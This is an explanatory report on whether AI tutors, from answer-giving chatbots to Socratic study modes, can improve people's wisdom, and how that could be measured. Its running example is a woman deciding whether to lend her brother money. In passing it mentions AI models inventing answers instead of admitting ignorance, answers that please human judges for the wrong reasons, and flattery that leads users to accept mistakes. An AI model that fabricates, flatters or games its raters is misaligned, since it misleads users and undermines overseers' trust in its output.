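# Can AI tutors make people wiser, and how would we know?

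## What wisdom means and what AI tutors do

An AI tutor is a computer program, today usually a chatbot, that helps a person learn something or think something through. Older tutoring software mostly covered subjects like algebra, where it could check the answer. Chatbots can discuss nearly anything, including whether to leave a job or how to look after an ageing parent, and some companies and researchers now want them to improve the user's thinking as well as supply answers. This works only if the user's own thinking improves. Someone who has talked through a hard decision with a chatbot may judge the next one better on their own, or may simply go back to the chatbot.

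In this report, wisdom means good judgement about difficult matters in life, combined with worthwhile aims. Philosophers and psychologists define it in several competing ways, and a tutor could make people wiser by one definition but not by another.

Suppose Nadia's younger brother asks to borrow $4,000 from her, which he says will clear his rent arrears before he starts a new job. He has borrowed from her twice before and paid her back once. Nadia has the money, but she had meant it for a new boiler, and no calculation can settle whether she should lend it to him.

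### Aristotle's practical wisdom

Aristotle separated theoretical wisdom, a deep knowledge of difficult things, from practical wisdom (*phronesis* in Greek), the ability to deliberate well about what makes for a good life as a whole. He gave the early philosophers Thales and Anaxagoras as examples of people with only theoretical wisdom (cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wisdom in Contemporary Analytic Philosophy*, 2026). He called what they knew "remarkable, admirable, difficult, and divine, but useless" because they were not looking for human goods.

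People need practical wisdom when good qualities conflict. Nadia is inclined to pay out of generosity, but also to keep the money for the boiler out of prudence. On Aristotle's view, a practically wise person sees which consideration should govern in this case, and needs long experience of life to do it. Rosalind Hursthouse, a modern philosopher in his tradition, adds perceptiveness, such as noticing that what looks like shiftiness is only embarrassment. Nadia has to make this kind of judgment on the phone with her brother.

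Philosophers also disagree about whether wise people have justified beliefs about how to live, knowledge of it, or understanding of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one argument for understanding, which is that hearing the truth about how to live from somebody else doesn't seem enough to make a person wise or fit to advise others. So if a chatbot tells Nadia the right thing to do and she does it, she has acted well but may be no wiser.

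Software that asks questions is often called "Socratic", after Socrates' habit of interrogating politicians, poets and craftsmen until it emerged that they knew less than they claimed. Some philosophers have drawn from this a humility theory of wisdom, the theory that people are wise to the extent that they don't believe they know the answers to the deepest questions. Humility alone isn't enough, because even a beginner in philosophy can honestly admit to knowing nothing. So a tutor that only made its users doubt themselves would not have made them wise, though most traditions agree that wisdom includes some humility.

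### Three psychological accounts

Psychologists started testing for wisdom in the 1980s, when Paul Baltes and his team in Berlin asked people to think aloud about invented dilemmas. In one, a 15-year-old girl wants to get married immediately. The team scored each answer from 0 to 7 using five criteria, according to Knowable Magazine's *What is wisdom, and can it be taught?*

- knowledge about life and human nature
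- strategies for handling life's circumstances and challenges
- understanding that people hold different values
- awareness that priorities shift with context
- the ability to tolerate uncertainty

This Berlin view treats wisdom as expertise in the conduct of life, comparable to a doctor's or a chess player's expertise in their field. High scorers tended to raise questions that would help the girl foresee the consequences, while others just told her what to do. Designers of questioning tutors want their software to do much the same. But people taking Baltes's test came up with the questions themselves, whereas a chatbot's user only has to answer them. It remains unclear whether users will ever think to ask such questions on their own.

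Robert Sternberg's balance theory defines wisdom partly by its purpose. In his account, wise people use what they know for a common good by balancing their own interests against other people's and society's, over both the short and the long term. Nadia would have to weigh her savings against her brother's tenancy, and next month against the next twenty years of their relationship. A detailed, knowledgeable answer that served only her own convenience would not be wise by this definition.

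In July 2019 a group of wisdom researchers met in Toronto to settle some of the confusion. *The Science of Wisdom in a Polarized World* (Grossmann, Weststrate and colleagues, 2020) presents the result, the Common Wisdom Model, which is based partly on a survey of scientists in the field. A reply to critics, *A Common Model Is Essential for a Cumulative Science of Wisdom* (Grossmann, Weststrate and colleagues, 2020), names the model's two components as "perspectival meta-cognition" and moral aspirations. Metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking. The perspectival kind covers the habits psychologists call wise reasoning: admitting the limits of one's knowledge, considering other viewpoints, expecting situations to change, and seeking to reconcile interests. The first of these habits is intellectual humility, which also includes being willing to revise a belief that may be wrong.

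In *Imagining and building wise machines*, Johnson, Karimi and colleagues explain why people need such habits. People already have many rules of thumb, but the rules conflict, as "look before you leap" does with "he who hesitates is lost". Nadia has "family comes first" and "never lend to someone who hasn't repaid you". To manage these rules she needs metacognition, which involves finding out what she doesn't know, choosing between rules that conflict, and checking whether the outcome makes sense. A chatbot would not give her these skills by supplying another rule of thumb.

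### Where the accounts disagree

Scholars disagree about whether wisdom is a single trait that a person carries from situation to situation. Aristotle came close to this view, holding that nobody can fully have one virtue without the others. *Wisdom Reconsidered* (Smith, Dorfman and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea on 499 North American adults over a year. Several times, participants recalled a bad experience and rated how much they had used four habits of wise reasoning. If wisdom were a single trait, people who scored high on one habit should score high on the others, and continue to do so over time. A statistical model that treated the habits as separate but connected fitted the answers better than a single-trait model, and people's use of the habits was less stable over time than their personality traits or well-being.

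These were people's own reports about their quarrels and setbacks, so they are weak evidence of how well those people reasoned, but they fit the direction of the field. Grossmann (2024), in *Wisdom*, describes wisdom as emerging differently in different environments, and notes that some researchers ask whether it belongs to the person or to the person's whole social setting. If that is right, an AI tutor might raise intellectual humility without affecting the search for compromise, or help Nadia deal with her brother but not with her boss.

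A sharper dispute is over whether wisdom requires good values. Nadia's brother may be very good at seeing things from her side. He anticipates her doubts, has an answer for each, and picks his moment. If wisdom consists only of reasoning habits, he has a fair amount of it. Aristotle would have called this cleverness, and Sternberg's definition excludes it because the aim is wrong. The Common Wisdom Model also excludes it, through a moral component that critics have called vague. Johnson and colleagues use a less demanding definition, in which the function of wisdom is to handle problems that analysis can't solve. They suggest that wisdom may include concern for others because this is often the most effective policy even for a selfish person. That seems too optimistic about one-off dealings with strangers, and they limit the suggestion to settings such as repeated dealings and cases where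 reputation matters.

The philosopher Jason Swartwood doubts that psychologists are measuring practical wisdom at all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that wisdom is an ideal of how people ought to be, and that data alone can't settle what that ideal includes. Experiments can still show whether people become humbler or more willing to compromise, but deciding whether that made them wiser also requires a judgement about their aims.

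Another objection to the common model concerns emotion. Glück (2020), in *The Important Difference Between Psychologists’ Labs and Real Life*, accepts the model as a description of wise reasoning but denies that it covers wise behaviour. After twenty years in the field, she could produce answers that would probably score as wise, yet in family conflicts and endless meetings she sometimes yells and slams doors, or would like to. She also cites an earlier survey in which 30 experts rated 47 characteristics for their importance to wisdom, from 1 to 9. Recognising the limits of one's knowledge scored highest, at 8.8, but empathy scored 8.3 and emotional regulation 8.0, and the common model leaves both out. Glück suspects that a model built from what everyone agreed on would inevitably leave them out. Her objection is a problem for AI tutors because typing to a chatbot is a calm activity. Nadia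 may not reason as well when her brother is crying on the phone as she does with the chatbot.

### Intelligence, knowledge and critical thinking

Intelligence, subject knowledge and critical thinking are related to wisdom, and each would help Nadia with part of her problem. Intelligence would help her work out quickly how long her savings would last. If she knew tenancy law, she would know how soon the landlord could evict him. Critical thinking means analysing and evaluating arguments and evidence before accepting a conclusion, and it would lead her to ask whether the new job exists and whether the dates are consistent. She could do all of this perfectly and still not know what she owes him, or whether refusing would be kinder.

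According to Johnson and colleagues, checking one's reasoning improves performance on well-structured tasks, where an answer is right or wrong, while wise reasoning is for ill-structured tasks, where several partly incompatible standpoints each have some merit. They give the example of a world-class cardiologist who recognizes the limits of her expertise and consults a junior colleague because he knows more about the patient's history.

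There is some evidence that wisdom is distinct from general cognitive ability. *Training for Wisdom* (Grossmann, Dorfman and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier findings that wise reasoning, unlike general cognitive ability, predicts well-being and helpful behaviour towards others. Wisdom is harder to separate from critical thinking. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science links intellectual humility to more critical thinking and to less overclaiming of knowledge. But a person can apply critical thinking one-sidedly. Nadia, for example, might use it to find flaws in her brother's story without examining her own motives.

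### Four kinds of AI system

The AI systems discussed here fill four roles. The same chatbot can fill any of them, depending on its instructions and what the user asks for.

An answering assistant gives a full answer when asked, as general chatbots usually do. If Nadia typed in her question, she would probably get a page with reasons for and against lending, a warning to lend only what she can afford to lose, and an offer to draft a loan agreement. The page might be very good, but it would leave her little to do except read it.

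A questioning tutor asks questions and gives hints before, or instead of, giving answers. It might ask Nadia what happened after the two earlier loans, how her brother would describe the situation, and what she wants their relationship to be like in five years. It would not offer a verdict, at least until she had tried to reach one herself.

The large AI companies now sell or give away this kind of tutor, mainly for schoolwork. OpenAI added one to ChatGPT in July 2025. According to OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025), it combines Socratic questions, hints, quizzes and prompts for self-reflection. At launch it ran on custom system instructions, which are text the company writes to steer the model. OpenAI conceded that this caused "some inconsistent behavior and mistakes across conversations" and planned to train the behaviour into its main models later. Users can switch study mode off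 mid-conversation, so a student who tires of questions can easily get direct answers instead.

OpenAI has since made the questions harder for younger users to avoid. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (OpenAI, August 2026) describes a version that applies automatically when a user gives an age between 13 and 17 or when OpenAI's system estimates that the user is under 18. OpenAI says that if a teenager asks for a quick answer, the chatbot can steer towards the steps and questions instead. Reminders redirect teenagers to study mode when they seem to be taking a shortcut through an assignment, and parents or teenagers can set hours when study mode is on by default.

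Google's equivalent, Guided Learning, prompts students with step-by-step questions instead of giving final answers. On November 3, Google announced the tool's worldwide launch in Google Classroom, its software for schools, and a pilot in Google Search for selected US schools (Rojas, 2026, *Google rolls out Guided Learning AI tool to schools worldwide*). Google's own announcement gives critical thinking as the aim (Phillips, 2026, *Designing responsible AI for learning*). The same day, Google said it would turn off its Gemini chatbot and Search for school accounts until schools choose to switch them on (Constantin, 2026, *Google will switch off Gemini for school students unless schools opt in*). Anthropic's chatbot Claude had a similar Learning Mode by mid-2025, which also prompts users to think for themselves, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches Study Mode for ChatGPT*.

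A reflection coach gets a person to look at an experience from another angle, without teaching a subject or recommending anything. A good model is a study by Grossmann and colleagues in which a simple computer program, not a chatbot, led people through a daily diary about their social lives. Some wrote about themselves in the third person, using their own names. A coach built on this idea would ask Nadia to describe the phone call as if it had happened to somebody else ("Nadia feels cornered because...") and then to say what she notices.

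An adviser considers someone's circumstances and recommends what to do. It might tell Nadia to pay $1,500 directly to the landlord as a gift and make clear that she won't lend any more. This advice could easily be better than anything she would have thought of herself. Whether she learns from it depends on what she does with the reasons behind it.

### Four possible results

Suppose a few hundred people use one of these systems for two months, and raters then score their reasoning about a new dilemma on a 0-to-7 scale like Baltes's. Similar people who never used the system average 3 throughout. The invented scores below illustrate the four possible outcomes.

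| Result | Score with the AI | A week later, without it | A year later, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting gain | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Gain that fades | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Gain only while the tool is present | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Loss | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The scores with the AI are identical in every row, so a study that tests people only while they are using the system can't tell a lasting gain from a loss. Telling them apart requires measuring unassisted performance, or how well a person does on a new task after the AI is gone. The strictest tests also measure transfer, the use of something learned in one setting on a different kind of problem. For Nadia, that might be deciding how to respond when a friend asks her to guarantee a lease.

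A gain that lasts only while the tool is present can still be useful, just as glasses help people see without improving their eyes. But some hard decisions leave no time to consult anything, and a person who can't judge without the tool will also struggle to notice when it is wrong. A loss is worse, because the person ends up with poorer judgment than if she had never used the tool. One cause is dependence, which means relying on a tool so much that one's own ability, confidence or willingness to try without it falls.

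### Randomised trials and effect sizes

"Where she would have been" is difficult to establish because nobody can observe it directly. Comparing people who chose to use an AI tutor with people who didn't is risky, because the two groups may have differed from the start. Both keen and struggling students might seek a tutor out, for example. In a randomised trial, researchers avoid this problem by assigning each person or class to a group by chance. With enough people or classes, the groups start out alike on average in everything, including things nobody thought to measure, so a later difference between them probably comes from the treatment.

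What the comparison group does also matters. In the diary study, Grossmann and colleagues randomly assigned 77 people to write in the third person and 72 to write in the usual first person. Both groups kept a diary for four weeks, so the habit of writing could not by itself explain a difference between them. Researchers call this kind of comparison group an active control.

An effect size says how large the difference was. Tests use different scales, so researchers divide the gap between the groups by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around the average:

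effect size = (average of treated group − average of comparison group) ÷ standard deviation

Researchers write the result as *d* or *g*, and usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors at a large US public university. Among sections of the same course, access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations. If grades in a course had a standard deviation of 10 points, that would be a drop of 3.7 points, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 36th percentile. Participation in the course's online learning system fell by 0.90 standard deviations, a very large effect. Liu and colleagues suggest that the tutor may have displaced students' existing learning activities.

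What a gain means depends on the test used to measure it. A gain of 0.3 on a quiz about this week's lesson would be far less remarkable than the same gain in how people handle a family quarrel six months later.

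## Why AI tutoring might build judgement or weaken it

In the trial by Liu and colleagues, course sections with access to an AI tutor ended up with lower grades. This may be because help can reduce learning when it does the part of a task that would have taught the person, even though it can also teach them to do the task. Supporters and critics of AI tutors mostly accept that both effects are possible, but disagree about which will be stronger when the subject is judgement.

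### How a tutor could build judgement

In Plato's dialogue *Meno*, Socrates asks an enslaved boy who has never studied geometry how to double the area of a square with two-foot sides. The boy says to double the sides, and Socrates' questions show him that this would quadruple the area. He tries three-foot sides, finds that wrong too, and admits he doesn't know. Socrates thinks the boy is better off, because now he will want to find out.

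The boy had assumed, without noticing, that area grows in proportion to length. People make similar assumptions in personal decisions. Nadia may be assuming that lending her brother the $4,000 is the only way to help him. A tutor could help her notice this assumption by asking what else he needs.

Plato's scene also shows the limits of the method. Socrates asks leading questions and himself draws the diagonal that solves the problem, so he does much of the boy's thinking for him. He also admits that the boy's new beliefs are like a dream, and will become knowledge only if someone asks the boy the same things many times in different ways. A chatbot can easily ask leading questions too, and a user may stop after one conversation.

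A chatbot can repeat itself as often as a student needs, and it can adjust its help. *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (2026) explains that teachers use the word "scaffolding" for timely support that lets a student do a task they couldn't otherwise do. Withdrawing that support as the student improves is called fading. A tutor might begin by asking Nadia how her brother would describe the earlier loans. A month later, on a different problem, it might ask only whose view she has left out, and eventually it might wait for her to bring up the missing view herself. A teacher with thirty pupils can rarely do this for each of them.

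According to *Agentic AI and Pedagogical Best Practice* (2026), human teachers struggle to judge when to withdraw help, and a chatbot's help is so much a part of the conversation that it is difficult to tell when to remove it. Software can partly manage this on programming tasks. *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency* (2026) compared three tutors. One wrote the complete program for the learner in three sessions out of five. Another withheld answers, but still ended up supplying the full answer in one session in six. The third adjusted its help to what the learner had just done, and supplied the full answer only once in sixteen sessions. Distress was half as common with the third tutor as with the one that simply withheld answers.

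These figures measure the tutors' behaviour, not whether anyone learned to program. A tutor can also see fairly easily when someone learning to program is ready for less help, because a program either runs or doesn't. It would have much less evidence for judging when Nadia is ready.

A chatbot also makes it easy to practise. Nadia could rehearse the phone call with her brother five times in an evening, or swap roles and coach an AI that plays the novice. But practice improves judgement only if the feedback is any good. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, mention that professional players of the board game Go improved after observing how AI programs play. A game of Go ends with a winner, but Nadia may not find out for years whether she was right to lend the money, and until then the chatbot can only give her another opinion.

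### Why less effort could mean less learning

*Do AI tutors empower or enslave learners?* (Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) draws on research into "desirable difficulties", which slow people down during practice but help them remember and apply what they learned. Examples are spreading practice over time, mixing different kinds of problem, recalling material from memory instead of rereading it, and waiting for feedback. Instant feedback, one of the main selling points of AI tutors, removes the last of these difficulties. Not all difficulty is useful, though. Struggling with a badly worded question, for example, teaches very little.

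AI can remove the useful effort through cognitive offloading, which means using an outside aid, such as a shopping list, to reduce the mental work a task requires. The worry about offloading is ancient. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of an Egyptian king who complains that writing will make people forgetful and give them only the appearance of wisdom.

That fear now looks overdone, as does the fear of calculators. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites two meta-analyses, which pooled the results of 79 and 54 classroom studies and found that calculators improved pupils' operational and problem-solving skills.

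Whether chatbots will turn out like calculators depends on what the user hands over. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) argues that offloading supports or weakens an ability depending on whether the person still produces, attempts and revises the work. A pupil with a calculator still decides what to add up. *Doom Researching* (2026) similarly distinguishes replacing single mental operations from replacing the reflection by which a person decides which questions matter and what to conclude. A chatbot that works out how long Nadia's savings would last is acting like a calculator. But if she asks it what to do about her brother, it takes over the work she would need to practise to become wiser, and the calculator studies give little reason to think that is harmless.

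People are also bad at noticing when they aren't learning. Favero and colleagues describe a study in which students in active classes learned more than students in smooth lectures but felt they had learned less, because they took the effort as a sign that they were learning poorly. A well-written page about lending to relatives could make Nadia think she has learned more than she has, because it reads easily and she agrees with every line. A maths student would discover this mistake in the exam, but Nadia would discover it only if she tried to explain the reasoning to somebody without looking at the page.

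### The assistance dilemma

These arguments favour opposite designs for a tutor. Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven, who study educational software, called this problem the assistance dilemma. *LLM Support for Mathematical Problem Posing* (2026) summarises it as deciding when a system should provide information and when it should withhold it so that learners have to produce it themselves. Learners who get too little help become stuck and frustrated, while those who get too much can finish the exercise without learning much.

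LearnLab's *Assistance dilemma* describes how much help to give students as a central dispute in the "education wars" between supporters of direct instruction and supporters of discovery. LearnLab, a research centre for the science of learning, doesn't expect either side to win, and wants researchers to work out the best level of help for a particular goal and a particular student's current knowledge.

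Students also make their own choices about help. *From Answer Generators to Reasoning Facilitators* (2026) draws on an account in which these choices depend on how much effort it takes to get help. If it takes too little, students overuse answers, and if it takes too much, they give up the chance to fix their mistake. If users can switch off a study mode mid-conversation, they can still get an answer with very little effort.

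Chatbots also make the dilemma harder, because they can do part of the work that a teacher wants to assess. If a chatbot drafts Nadia's message to her brother, nobody can tell from the message how well she reasoned.

Leaving someone to work out a problem alone usually risks more harm in a real decision than in a classroom exercise. A pupil who struggles with an equation for an hour loses only that hour. But if the landlord plans to evict Nadia's brother on Friday and the chatbot can tell that the eviction notice is invalid, it would be perverse to keep quiet so that she can work it out herself. A sensible tutor would probably give her facts freely and hold back only on how to weigh them, although its choice of which facts to mention would already influence how she weighs them.

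### Whether anyone can teach virtue

*Meno* opens with the question of whether people acquire virtue through teaching, through practice or by nature. Socrates argues that if virtue is a kind of knowledge, there should be people who teach it, but he can't find any. Pericles and other admired Athenians had their sons trained in skills such as riding and wrestling, yet failed to pass on their own goodness.

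Socrates suggests that such men may never have had knowledge and got by on true opinion. Someone who has never travelled the road to the town of Larissa, but has a correct opinion about it, will guide others there as well as someone who knows the way. But people tend to lose true opinions until they have worked out the reasons behind them. Nadia could lose a correct answer she got from a chatbot in the same way.

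Aristotle, in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, put more weight on practice. He wrote that people become just by doing just things, as builders learn by building. He compared those who only talk about virtue to patients who listen carefully to the doctor but ignore the prescription. He also noticed that young people can be excellent at mathematics without being practically wise, because they haven't experienced enough particular situations.

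If he was right, no amount of conversation with a tutor will be enough. A tutor might still help people learn more from what happens to them. For example, it could get Nadia to write down what she expects her brother to do with the money, then show her the note a year later.

### A moral adviser or a Socratic assistant

Philosophers have returned to this dispute in designing software for moral decisions. In *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) observe that people often fall short of their own standards. Someone who cares about animal welfare may not have time to research every restaurant, and fear of an outcome makes it seem more likely than it is. They propose an adviser that would gather the relevant facts and recommend the option that best fits the user's values. Experts would build in basic limits, such as not advising killing or stealing, and a user could choose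 a version programmed by Catholic experts.

Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, object that a machine that makes recommendations based on a user's values leaves her too passive. Once she has entered her values, she can only accept or reject the recommendation. She doesn't need to see how it follows from those values, so if the machine stopped working, she might decide little better than she did before using it. The machine also gives her little reason to question the values themselves.

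Giubilini and Savulescu partly answer this. Suppose the adviser told a committed utilitarian, who wants to do as much good as possible for everyone, to give most of her income to charity. She might balk, and would then have to rethink either her principle or her sense of what she owes. That looks like learning, but it happens only when the advice is surprising and the user bothers to argue with it. She would accept advice she finds agreeable, which is presumably most of it, without examining it.

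Lara and Deckers propose a Socratic assistant instead. The user offers a solution first, the assistant questions it, and the user makes the final decision. The assistant would check the facts behind the judgement, point out vague words and gaps in the logic, and compare the conclusion with debates in ethics and with common sense. It would also warn the user that a bad night's sleep or a missed meal could affect their judgement. If Nadia said that another loan would be unfair, it might ask what she means by "unfair" and whether she would apply the same rule to a friend.

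Older teaching software already worked a little like this. Lara and Deckers describe a program about Dax Cowart, a badly burned accident victim who insisted that his doctors stop treating him. The program periodically asked users whether the doctors should let him die, then presented other information and points of view that might change their minds, including interviews with Cowart, his mother, his doctor and his lawyer.

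Their assistant may be less neutral than they hope. Deciding which facts are relevant, or which word is too vague, involves a view about what matters. They also want it to advise people on how to carry out their decisions, so its role seems close to an adviser's.

Landes and colleagues also favour the Socratic design, and they object to simply following good advice. A listener can take a friend's word that it's raining, or look where the friend points and see the rain for herself. For most facts, the friend's word is enough. But someone who accepts a moral verdict on another's word gets the right answer without understanding why it is right, and she needs that understanding when the next case looks different. She may know that she shouldn't steal from a friend, but not know whether she can borrow something without asking.

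Asking questions doesn't guarantee understanding either. "Are you sure you want to order steak?" is practically an instruction, while a user can argue with a flat assertion. For Landes and colleagues, people have to find the machine's words worth thinking about without treating them as authoritative, and no designer can fully control that. *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (Lara, 2021) argues that AI could improve on human moral teaching only if it aimed to strengthen people's capacity to decide for themselves.

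### Does the teacher have to be wise?

In another of Plato's dialogues, the *Theaetetus*, Socrates compares himself to a midwife who delivers other people's ideas and has no wisdom of his own. If a teacher can do this, an AI tutor need not be wise either. Landes and colleagues imagine a biologist whose coworker always jokes that she has messed up her statistics. One day the joke prompts her to check her draft, and she finds a real mistake that the coworker knew nothing about. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) makes a related point, that a diagram can help someone construct a proof even though the diagram doesn't understand it.

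To ask good questions reliably, though, a tutor has to notice when its usual ones don't fit the situation. Johnson and colleagues give the example of Willa, who tells her quarrelling children to put their relationship ahead of money, but would question that advice if one child were taking advantage of the other. Similarly, if Nadia's brother is manipulating her, a tutor that keeps asking her to see his side will do harm, even though that is usually a good question.

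In a 2025 draft of their paper, Johnson and colleagues described AI as weak at this sort of self-monitoring because models misjudged their own abilities and often invented answers instead of admitting ignorance. Models have improved a lot since then, so this criticism may be partly out of date. According to Warwick Business School's *Coding wisdom*, which announced the 2026 journal version, Johnson still compares AI to a child genius that needs wisdom from its human parents. Johnson and colleagues also noted in the draft that, in training, an answer can please a human judge for the wrong reasons, and this problem may persist in better models.

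How much wisdom an AI tutor needs depends on its role. A printed list of good questions needs none of its own, because the wisdom came from its author. A chatbot that improvises its questions needs some, and an adviser whose conclusions people follow needs the most.

### If the AI is always at hand

Perhaps unassisted judgement hardly matters when most people carry a phone all day. In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that an outside resource such as a notebook can count as part of a person's mind, but only if it is reliably available, regularly used and well integrated with the person's own thinking. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), Clark applies the idea to AI and writes that it is "our basic nature to build hybrid thinking systems". On this extended-mind view, testing Nadia without her chatbot could mean testing her without part of her mind.

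The objection does expose a common mistake. Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* that when a person does worse after losing a useful tool, this doesn't show that the tool did any damage. She may do worse only because she no longer has its help. To find out whether the AI changed her, researchers have to keep following the comparison group as well, because those people go on learning too.

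It would be simpler to ask users whether a chatbot is extending their thinking or making them dependent. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* suggests that they are often uniquely placed to provide evidence of this, but the students who underrated their active classes show that people can misjudge their own progress.

A more basic difficulty for the extended-mind view is that someone has to notice when the AI is wrong. *Can AI-Assisted Inquiry Enhance Students' Decision-Making Skills in Socio-Scientific Issues?* (2026) describes automation bias, the tendency to accept an AI's suggestions even when they are mistaken. Flattery from a chatbot can make people accept the mistakes more readily. Clark seems to accept some of this, since according to *Doom Researching* he calls for "extended cognitive hygiene", meaning critical habits for deciding what to let AI do. People need to have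 those habits themselves. A second chatbot could check the first, but if they disagreed, Nadia would have to choose between them.

Bad advice can also affect people's judgement after they stop using the AI. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues cite a study in which medical trainees who had received advice from a biased AI repeated its bias when they later worked alone.

This reply gets weaker as AI gets more accurate. Hardly anyone double-checks a calculator. But people can verify a calculator's answers, while Nadia can't look up what she owes her brother.

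Even excellent advice depends on what a person wants. A chatbot can explain how to protect Nadia's savings or the relationship, but somebody has to decide how much each matters. Giubilini and Savulescu's adviser takes its values from the user, so it relies on her having thought about them. If she lets the AI supply the values too, it is hard to say in what sense the decision is hers. A defender of the extended mind could answer that people have always absorbed values from parents and priests. They have, but many children grow up to reject some of what their parents taught them, and that takes judgement of their own.

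People also have to answer for their decisions. If Nadia refuses the loan and her brother asks why, "the chatbot advised it" is a weak answer. Landes and colleagues cite the philosopher Iskra Fileva, who argues that everyone has a duty to use their own moral reasoning. A community finds its mistakes because its members question its authorities, and a person who only defers leaves that questioning to others. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, similarly want AI to inform citizens' political choices but leave the decisions to them.

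These replies establish that people need at least enough judgement of their own to question advice, know what they want and explain themselves. They don't count against using AI for help beyond that.

### What each side predicts

Both sides can accept that people will reason better while the AI is helping them, but they expect different things to happen afterwards.

| What researchers could check | If AI tutoring builds judgement | If AI tutoring weakens judgement |
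|---|---|---|
| A new dilemma, without the AI | Users do better than similar people who never had it | Users do no better, or do worse |
| A different kind of problem | Some of the gain carries over | Any gain is limited to the kind they practised |
| Several more months of use | Users need the tutor less | Users turn to it sooner, and give up sooner without it |
| Confidence | Users' confidence matches their performance | Users feel more capable than they are |

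Many supporters and sceptics of AI tutoring would expect a tutor that asks questions to do less harm than an assistant that gives answers, because users do more of the attempting and revising themselves. Supporters also expect users to start asking themselves the tutor's questions. A sceptic can reply that the real skill, as on Baltes's wisdom test, is coming up with the questions, and that users get no practice at this if the tutor always supplies them.

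Johnson and colleagues ask, without settling the question, whether wide use of wise AI would lead people to offload their metacognition, causing "a decline in human wisdom", or would work as a prosthetic that makes people wiser in practice. The answer could be mixed. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues stress that a person's abilities don't all have to improve or decline together. For example, users might get better at answering questions but worse at thinking of them.

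Researchers could test the two predictions by giving people who have spent months with a questioning tutor a new dilemma to write about without prompts. If the tutor's supporters are right, participants will write down the kinds of question the tutor used to ask. If the sceptics are right, participants will raise few questions of their own, even though they could answer such questions well if someone asked.

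## How to measure whether someone has become wiser

Once participants have written about a new dilemma, somebody has to decide whether their answers show better judgement than before. No existing test can settle this alone. In *How to measure wisdom*, Glück, König and colleagues (2013) gave four established wisdom tests to 170 adults in Carinthia, Austria. If all four measured the same thing, people who scored high on one should have scored high on the others. But four of the six correlations between pairs of tests were 0.30 or lower. At a correlation of 0.30, scores on one test account for only 9% of the variation in scores on the other.

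A good test has to be reliable, meaning it gives consistent results, and valid, meaning it measures the right thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Critical Thinking* gives the example of a bathroom scale that always shows too low a weight, which is reliable but not valid. A better scale would reveal the error. Wisdom researchers have no better measure to compare a test against, so they check whether high scorers also do other things that wise people ought to do.

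### Questionnaires about oneself

The cheapest method is to ask people to rate themselves. The General Intellectual Humility Scale contains statements such as "I accept that my beliefs and attitudes may be wrong", which people rate from 1 to 5. Broader wisdom questionnaires typically use statements such as "I always try to look at all sides of a problem".

Nadia's brother might sincerely give himself a 5 for both, while Nadia, who has lain awake wondering whether she is being unfair to him, might give herself a 3. Rudnev, Rodriguez de la Rosa and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring intellectual humility through situated behavior*, call this the humility paradox. Arrogant people may overrate their humility because they don't notice their limits, while humble people notice their lapses and mark themselves down. The argument relies on a well-known finding that the least skilled people overestimate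 themselves the most. *Skill and self-knowledge* accepts that this happens on many intellectual tasks, but disputes the usual explanation, that lacking a skill also makes people unable to see that they lack it. High scores are therefore hard to interpret, and it would be wrong to assume that the people who get them are secretly arrogant.

Scores on humility questionnaires are also a poor guide to how people think. Costello and colleagues (2023), cited in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, found that the questionnaires failed to predict metacognitive skill. Gollwitzer (2024), in *Intellectual humility as a tool to combat false beliefs*, studied people who held false beliefs about vaccines or the 2020 US election. The humbler ones looked at more information contradicting their belief, and those who looked at more were more likely to move away from the belief. But humility did not directly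 predict giving the belief up.

Wisdom questionnaires predict answers to other questionnaires better than open-ended tests do, perhaps because the same answering habits affect both questionnaires. In *Wisdom and value orientations*, one self-rated wisdom scale correlated significantly with six of the values people endorsed, and another with five. Of three open-ended tests, one correlated significantly with a single value and the other two with none.

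A more serious problem in a trial of an AI tutor is that the training can teach participants the desired answers. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (Mahjabin and Baten, 2026) tested a chatbot that explained intellectual humility to people and had them apply the idea and invent examples of it. Participants filled in a six-item humility questionnaire before and after. Someone who has just discussed why it is good to admit being wrong knows which answers look good. They may also sincerely see themselves differently without changing how they argue with their relatives.

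Training can also hide a real improvement in people's self-ratings. If Nadia learns how much it takes to see her brother's side properly, she may honestly lower her self-rating from 4 to 3 even though she has become better at it.

### Questions about a particular disagreement

People may find it easier to report what they did on a particular occasion than what they are like in general. Brienza, Kung and colleagues (2018), in *Wisdom, Bias, and Balance*, based the Situated Wise Reasoning Scale on this idea. Participants recall a recent conflict and describe where and when it happened and what they thought and felt. They then rate 21 statements about what they did at the time, such as "Made an effort to take the other person's perspective". People who deceive themselves or try to impress others tended to score higher on general wisdom questionnaires, but they did not appear to score higher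 on the new scale in a project with 4,463 participants.

Rudnev and colleagues simplified the method further for use in Honduran villages where a quarter of participants had no primary education. Each participant describes any recent disagreement, one in which they turned out to be right, and one in which they turned out to be wrong. An interviewer asks whether they "listened carefully to what the other person was saying" and, if so, how much. In a US sample, scores correlated at only 0.28 with the General Intellectual Humility Scale, so it matters a great deal which measure a study uses.

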